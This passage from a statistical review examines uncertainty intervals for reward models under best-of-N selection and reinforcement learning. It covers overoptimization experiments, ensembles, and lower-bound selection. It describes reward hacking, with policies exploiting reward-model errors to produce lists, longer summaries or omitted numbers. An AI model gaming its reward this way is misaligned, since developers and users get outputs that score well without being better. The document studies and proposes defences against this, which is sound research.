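Human labels could replace the artificial truth on the test pairs, but each pair would need many votes. If an interval has a standard error of 0.3 and exactly 95% coverage, and 70% of people prefer the first answer, then with 100 votes per pair, noise in the measured log odds would lower the apparent coverage to about 89%. With 400 votes it would be 93.5%, close enough to the true coverage to detect a serious failure. A collection of a million human comparisons could be split into 20 separate training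 sets of 50,000. That would be enough for a useful estimate of average coverage over many pairs, but too few to judge any single pair precisely.

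## Whether an interval survives selection and optimization

In the coverage experiments, the researchers fixed the test points in advance. A developer instead uses a reward model to search for answers, either by keeping the highest-scoring of N candidates (best-of-N) or by training the language model to produce high-scoring answers. The search favours answers whose scores happen to be too high, and it can reach answers unlike any in the training data. An interval valid for a randomly chosen answer can therefore fail for the answer the search returns. Liu, Shi and Sun argue that the relevant quantity is the loss of true utility at the chosen answer, not the reward model's average error. They compare the problem to selective inference, which concerns estimates that analysts pick after seeing the data.

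### The highest score among 128 answers

Suppose 128 answers to a prompt are equally good, and their estimated rewards have independent normal errors with the same standard error. The winner is then the answer with the largest error. The largest of 128 standard normal draws averages 2.6, so the winner's score is too high by about 2.6 standard errors. Its 95% interval lies wholly above the true reward unless all 128 errors stay below 1.96 standard errors. The probability of this failure is

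$$1-0.975^{128}=0.96.$$

| Candidates | Average overstatement, in standard errors | Winner's interval wholly above the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.5% |
| 4 | 1.0 | 10% |
| 16 | 1.8 | 33% |
| 128 | 2.6 | 96% |

The effect is weaker if the answers differ in quality. Let $\tau$ be the standard deviation of the true rewards and $s$ that of the errors. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) shows that if the true rewards and errors are both normally distributed, a share $\tau^2/(\tau^2+s^2)$ of an answer's lead over the average score is real. With $\tau=s$, half of the winner's lead is real, and the winner's nominal 95% interval contains its true reward about 57% of the time. With $\tau=3s$, nine tenths of the lead is real and coverage is 88%.

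Shrinking every score toward the average by this share removes the bias. A Bayesian interval around the shrunken score keeps its coverage after selection, because it already accounts for all the scores, so picking the highest adds no information. However, both results require the correct distribution of true rewards, which a developer has to estimate from the same comparisons.

With normal errors of equal variance, selection distorts the estimated reward, but the answer with the highest score still has the highest expected true reward. Increasing N never lowers the expected true reward of the selected answer.

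Reinforcement learning also favors answers that the reward model overrates. If the penalty for leaving the reference policy has strength $b=0.1$, overrating an answer by 0.3 makes it 20 times as likely relative to the others. If the errors are normal with standard error $s$ and independent of the true rewards, training raises the average error from zero to $s^2/b$. For $s=0.3$ and $b=0.1$ that is 0.9, or three standard errors, about the same as from keeping the highest-scoring of 450 equally good answers. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) finds that the gap between training on the true reward and training on an estimate grows exponentially with the size of the error and with $1/b$.

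### Errors from one shared parameter

In a linear head, the errors $\phi^\top(\hat w-w^*)$ on different answers are correlated because they all come from the same $\hat w$. Suppose the correlation is 0.9 across 128 equally good answers. The shared part of the errors shifts all the scores equally, so it doesn't affect which answer scores highest. The highest score is then too high by only $2.6\sqrt{1-0.9}=0.8$ standard errors. But the top answer's lead over the average answer also has a smaller standard error, and the lead is still too high by 2.6 of these smaller standard errors. Since only reward differences matter, the correlation offers little protection against the effect of selection.

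Sharing estimated weights across answers helps more when there are few features. With a single feature whose true weight is zero, all answers are equally good, and the winner's interval misses only if $\hat w$ is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. That happens in 5% of datasets, however many answers the developer searches, but in those datasets the intervals miss for every answer to every prompt. With 2,048 features, the errors on 128 answers can be almost independent.

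Simultaneous intervals remain valid after selection because, with 95% probability, all of them contain their targets at once. For a fixed list of N answers, one can divide the 5% error rate by N (the Bonferroni method), whatever the correlations. Reinforcement learning has no fixed list, so the intervals must hold for every possible feature vector. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$|\phi^\top(\hat w-w^*)| \le \sqrt{\frac{\phi^\top V\phi}{n}}\;\sqrt{n(\hat w-w^*)^\top V^{-1}(\hat w-w^*)}.$$

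The first factor is the usual standard error. In the classical limit, the square of the second factor has a chi-square distribution with $p$ degrees of freedom, and its 95% quantile gives the multiplier.

| Intervals that must all hold | Multiplier | Width relative to an ordinary interval |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, chosen in advance | 1.96 | 1 |
| 128 answers to one prompt | 3.55 | 1.8 |
| 128 answers to each of 805 prompts | 5.03 | 2.6 |
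| Every possible answer, 3 features | 2.80 | 1.4 |
| Every possible answer, 2,048 features | 46.4 | 24 |

Intervals therefore need to widen only modestly to cover all N answers in best-of-N, although the normal approximation has to be accurate far out in the tails. Intervals that cover every answer a policy might learn to give are too wide to use.

Another option is to split the comparisons, training one head on half of them to pick the answer and a second head on the other half to judge it. The second head's errors played no part in the selection, so an ordinary interval from it stays valid after any amount of search, though it is about 1.4 times as wide as one from all the data. This works only for errors that the two heads do not share. According to *Helping or Herding?*, Bai and colleagues (2022) trained two reward models on separate halves of their data and optimized against one of them.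 Both models' scores rose, but a gap opened between them as the policy moved away from its starting point. Both models came from the same pretraining data, so the gap probably understates the true error.

Conformal prediction can also be adapted to selection if people can rate answers directly. The developer runs best-of-128 on the calibration prompts and collects ratings for the winners. New winners are then exchangeable with the calibration winners, so the interval is valid for them. The developer has to repeat this whenever N, the reward model or the policy changes.

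### Answers unlike the training data

Simultaneous intervals account for selection but still assume that the model is correct for every answer the search might find. If it is, the linear-head variance $z^\top Vz/n$ is already larger for answers that differ in features that varied little in the comparison data. Suppose a developer has 10,000 comparisons, each contributing about $0.2\,zz^\top$ of information, and two uncorrelated features whose differences have variances of 1 and 0.01. For two answers that differ by 1 in the first feature, the estimated reward difference has a standard error of 0.022. If the search finds an answer that differs by 3 in the second feature instead, the standard error is 0.67, thirty times as large.

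The interval widens for a new kind of answer only if its features differ from those in the training data. If a language model gives nearly the same hidden state to an answer with real citations and one with invented citations, their estimated rewards have nearly the same standard error, even if the training data contained no invented citations.

The linear model must also still hold. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model that learns to prefer longer answers from data in which longer answers are better. Suppose each additional 100 words adds 0.5 to the true reward up to 400 words and subtracts 0.5 beyond that, while the training answers have 100 to 300 words. The fitted slope is 0.5 per 100 words, with a standard error of 0.02. The model therefore predicts that a 1,000-word answer will score 4.0 higher than a 200-word one, with an interval from 3.7 to 4.3. The true difference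 is −2.0. The interval is eight times as wide as the one for a 100-word difference, but the prediction is still off by more than 37 standard errors.

### Experiments on overoptimization

Overoptimization occurs when further search raises the estimated reward but lowers the true one. To measure it, Gao and colleagues used the InstructGPT reward model as a gold model, whose scores they treated as the true reward. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, then optimized a language model against each proxy.

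With $d$ for the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the starting policy, the gold reward followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}=d(\alpha-\beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

The first formula was chosen using data up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000. The gain it predicts peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence because $d$ is the square root of the divergence. Since best-of-N has a divergence of $\log N-(N-1)/N$, a gain that peaked at 100 candidates would disappear only at about five million. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

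Independent normal errors cannot explain the decline, because with such errors the true reward would keep rising with the score. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers outside the training distribution. Heavy-tailed errors are another possible cause. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train no separate reward model. It used win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of gold rewards.

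These experiments used small models by current standards. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the N up to 8,192 that gave the highest average gold reward on 128 new prompts. The gain in gold reward at this N grew roughly like the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons $M$.

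Their theory treats answers as independent normal draws with standard deviation $\sigma$. Comparisons reveal nothing about answers outside the dataset, which contains at most $2M$ of them. If a share $p$ of all answers suits any given prompt (here $p$ is not the number of parameters), the expected gain is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $K$ is the allowed divergence. Ten times as much data would shorten a classical interval by a factor of 3.2. Going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises this limit by only 10%, from 4.7 to 5.2 standard deviations, even with $p=1$. More accurate rewards on average therefore need not permit much more search.

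The experiment supports slow growth more strongly than it supports this formula. For the smallest proxy, the square-root-logarithmic curve fits about as well as a plain logarithm ($R^2$ of 0.992 against 0.990), though the larger proxies favour the first. The cap on N would also flatten the curve if the largest datasets could have supported more search. Real reward models generalize to answers that nobody compared, which the theory excludes.

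### Ensembles under optimization

An ensemble could reduce overoptimization if its members disagree about the answers that the search exploits. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They used a 7-billion-parameter reward model for the gold scores, and in some runs a quarter of the labels were wrong. They compared the ensemble's average score, its lowest score, and its average minus a multiple of the variance between members.

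In best-of-N sampling with N up to 12,500, the ensembles raised the final gold reward by up to about 30% over a single model with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Averaging still led to overoptimization with noisy labels, while the two conservative scores did not. In reinforcement learning, the conservative scores also needed a small penalty of 0.01 for moving away from the starting policy. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

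*Helping or Herding?* reached a less favourable conclusion with human preference data. The team pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes and fine-tuned each one five times, giving 25 reward models per task and size. These were almost equally accurate on ordinary test pairs, but two with different pretraining disagreed more than half the time when picking the best of 16 answers. For summaries of Reddit posts, a larger reward model compared the chosen answers with the original policy's. With 3 billion parameters per model, the largest size used in the ensembles, the chosen answers won 85.3% of the time for single models, 87.3% for ensembles with shared pretraining and 90% for ensembles with separate pretraining. Subtracting the standard deviation from the ensemble's mean reward rarely did much better than using the mean alone.

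All the ensemble members still shared some errors. After reinforcement learning for helpfulness, about half of the answers from the model trained with the ensemble were lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length. When the reward measured factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. *Helping or Herding?* attributes these failures to a known weakness of ensembles, which can underestimate uncertainty far from the training data because their members extrapolate in the same way.

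*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that a single network with three linear heads reached about the same gold reward as three separate models. This design takes less compute but does not correct errors in the shared network. Monteiro Paes and colleagues later proved that training on a growing ensemble approaches the result of training on the true reward if the members' errors are unbiased, but that reward hacking persists at any ensemble size if the members share errors.

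### Choosing by a lower bound

Pessimistic best-of-N replaces each score with the lower end of its interval, so an answer needs a reward that is both high and well estimated. The argument for it is short. Let $L(y)$ be the lower bound, $y^*$ the best candidate and $\hat y$ the one with the highest bound. If all the intervals hold, then

$$r(y^*)-r(\hat y)\;\le\; r(y^*)-L(\hat y)\;\le\; r(y^*)-L(y^*).$$

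The loss is therefore at most the full width of the best answer's interval. Errors on bad answers do not matter, so the data only need to cover good answers well. Zhu and colleagues had already shown that a policy trained on the plain estimate can fail where one trained on a pessimistic estimate succeeds.

Liu and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for their linear head, with a loss that shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. The bound requires the estimated weights to lie inside a joint confidence region, and they note that the level $\alpha$ depends on the number of parameters. With 2,048 features, joint 95% coverage requires the multiplier of 46.4, which corresponds to a pointwise $\alpha$ below $10^{-400}$. With the usual multiplier of 1.96, the theorem's condition would almost never hold.

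They also tested the method on the 805 AlpacaFarm prompts, with 128 answers to each from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. They selected answers using the reward model they had trained on PRISM, then scored the selected answers with another reward model, Eurus-RM-7B. They compared the lower bound with the point score under plain best-of-N and three versions with an added penalty, each at five values of N. The lower bound did better in 17 of the 20 comparisons.

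| Candidates | Plain best-of-N, point score | Plain best-of-N, lower bound | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 253.0 | 254.7 | 1.7 |
| 40 | 294.7 | 299.8 | 5.1 |
| 60 | 276.2 | 281.9 | 5.7 |
| 80 | 258.9 | 261.6 | 2.7 |
| 128 | 244.3 | 249.7 | 5.5 |

The median difference over all 20 comparisons is 2.6 points, or about 1%, and the paper gives no standard errors. If the comparisons were independent, 17 or more wins would be unlikely by chance (a two-sided probability of 0.3%). But the comparisons reuse the same prompts, answers and fitted head, so they amount to far fewer than 20 independent tests.

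The lower bound also did not prevent overoptimization. As the number of candidates rose from 40 to 128, the Eurus score of plain best-of-N fell by 50.5 points with point scores and by 50.1 with lower bounds. All three penalized versions also declined over that range, with or without the bound. The standard errors barely reflected whatever the search was exploiting.

### Usefulness without coverage

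Choosing answers by their lower bounds can improve the choice even if the stated coverage is wrong. If all the intervals have the same width, subtracting that width from every score leaves the ranking unchanged, so any benefit comes from differences in width between answers. For example, penalizing disagreement within the ensembles of Coste and colleagues helped, even though the disagreement reflected only training randomness.

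Picking the answer with the highest lower confidence bound can lead to a worse choice even when the intervals have correct coverage. Suppose true rewards are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One answer has an estimated reward of 0.5 with a standard error of 0.1, and another has 2.2 with a standard error of 1.0. After shrinkage, their expected rewards are 0.5 and 1.1, so the second is the better choice. The lower ends of their 95% intervals are 0.30 and 0.24, so this rule picks the first. Subtracting only half a standard error picks the second, although the true reward exceeds that bound just 69% of the time for an answer chosen in advance. A developer who wants the highest average reward should tune the multiplier on the standard error using validation prompts, regardless of the nominal coverage it implies.

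Coverage matters when developers rely on the stated error rate. For example, they might replace an existing answer only if the new one is better with 95% confidence, or stop increasing N once there is no longer evidence of improvement. A tuned multiplier may work for one policy and one value of N but fail when either changes, and retuning it requires new labels. A valid simultaneous interval would keep its stated error rate as N grows, as long as the model's assumptions hold. None of the optimization experiments described here tested this, and *RewardUQ* left out reinforcement learning to study the uncertainty estimates in isolation.

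A suitable test could adapt the retraining experiment proposed for measuring coverage, with an existing reward model as the gold reward and about 100 fresh datasets. For each prompt, the developer would generate one baseline answer and N candidates, and replace the baseline only if the lower bound on the winner's reward advantage is above zero. The test would compare the following bounds:

- a simultaneous 95% bound, used without tuning;
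- a bound with the same standard errors and a multiplier tuned at N = 16;
- a bound with a tuned multiplier and the standard errors shuffled among the answers to each prompt.

The shuffled version would show whether the widths contain any useful information. The researchers would then raise N to 128 and 1,024 and switch to a policy trained against the reward model, without retuning anything. For each bound, they would record the average gold reward, how often the interval for the winner's advantage contains the true value, and the share of prompts on which the rule replaces the baseline with a worse answer. Standard errors should come from the variation between the 100 datasets, because all prompts in one run share the same fitted parameters. Coverage would have value of its own if, under the new conditions, the simultaneous bound kept harmful replacements below 5%, the tuned bound did not,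 and the simultaneous bound still accepted enough improvements to be worth using.
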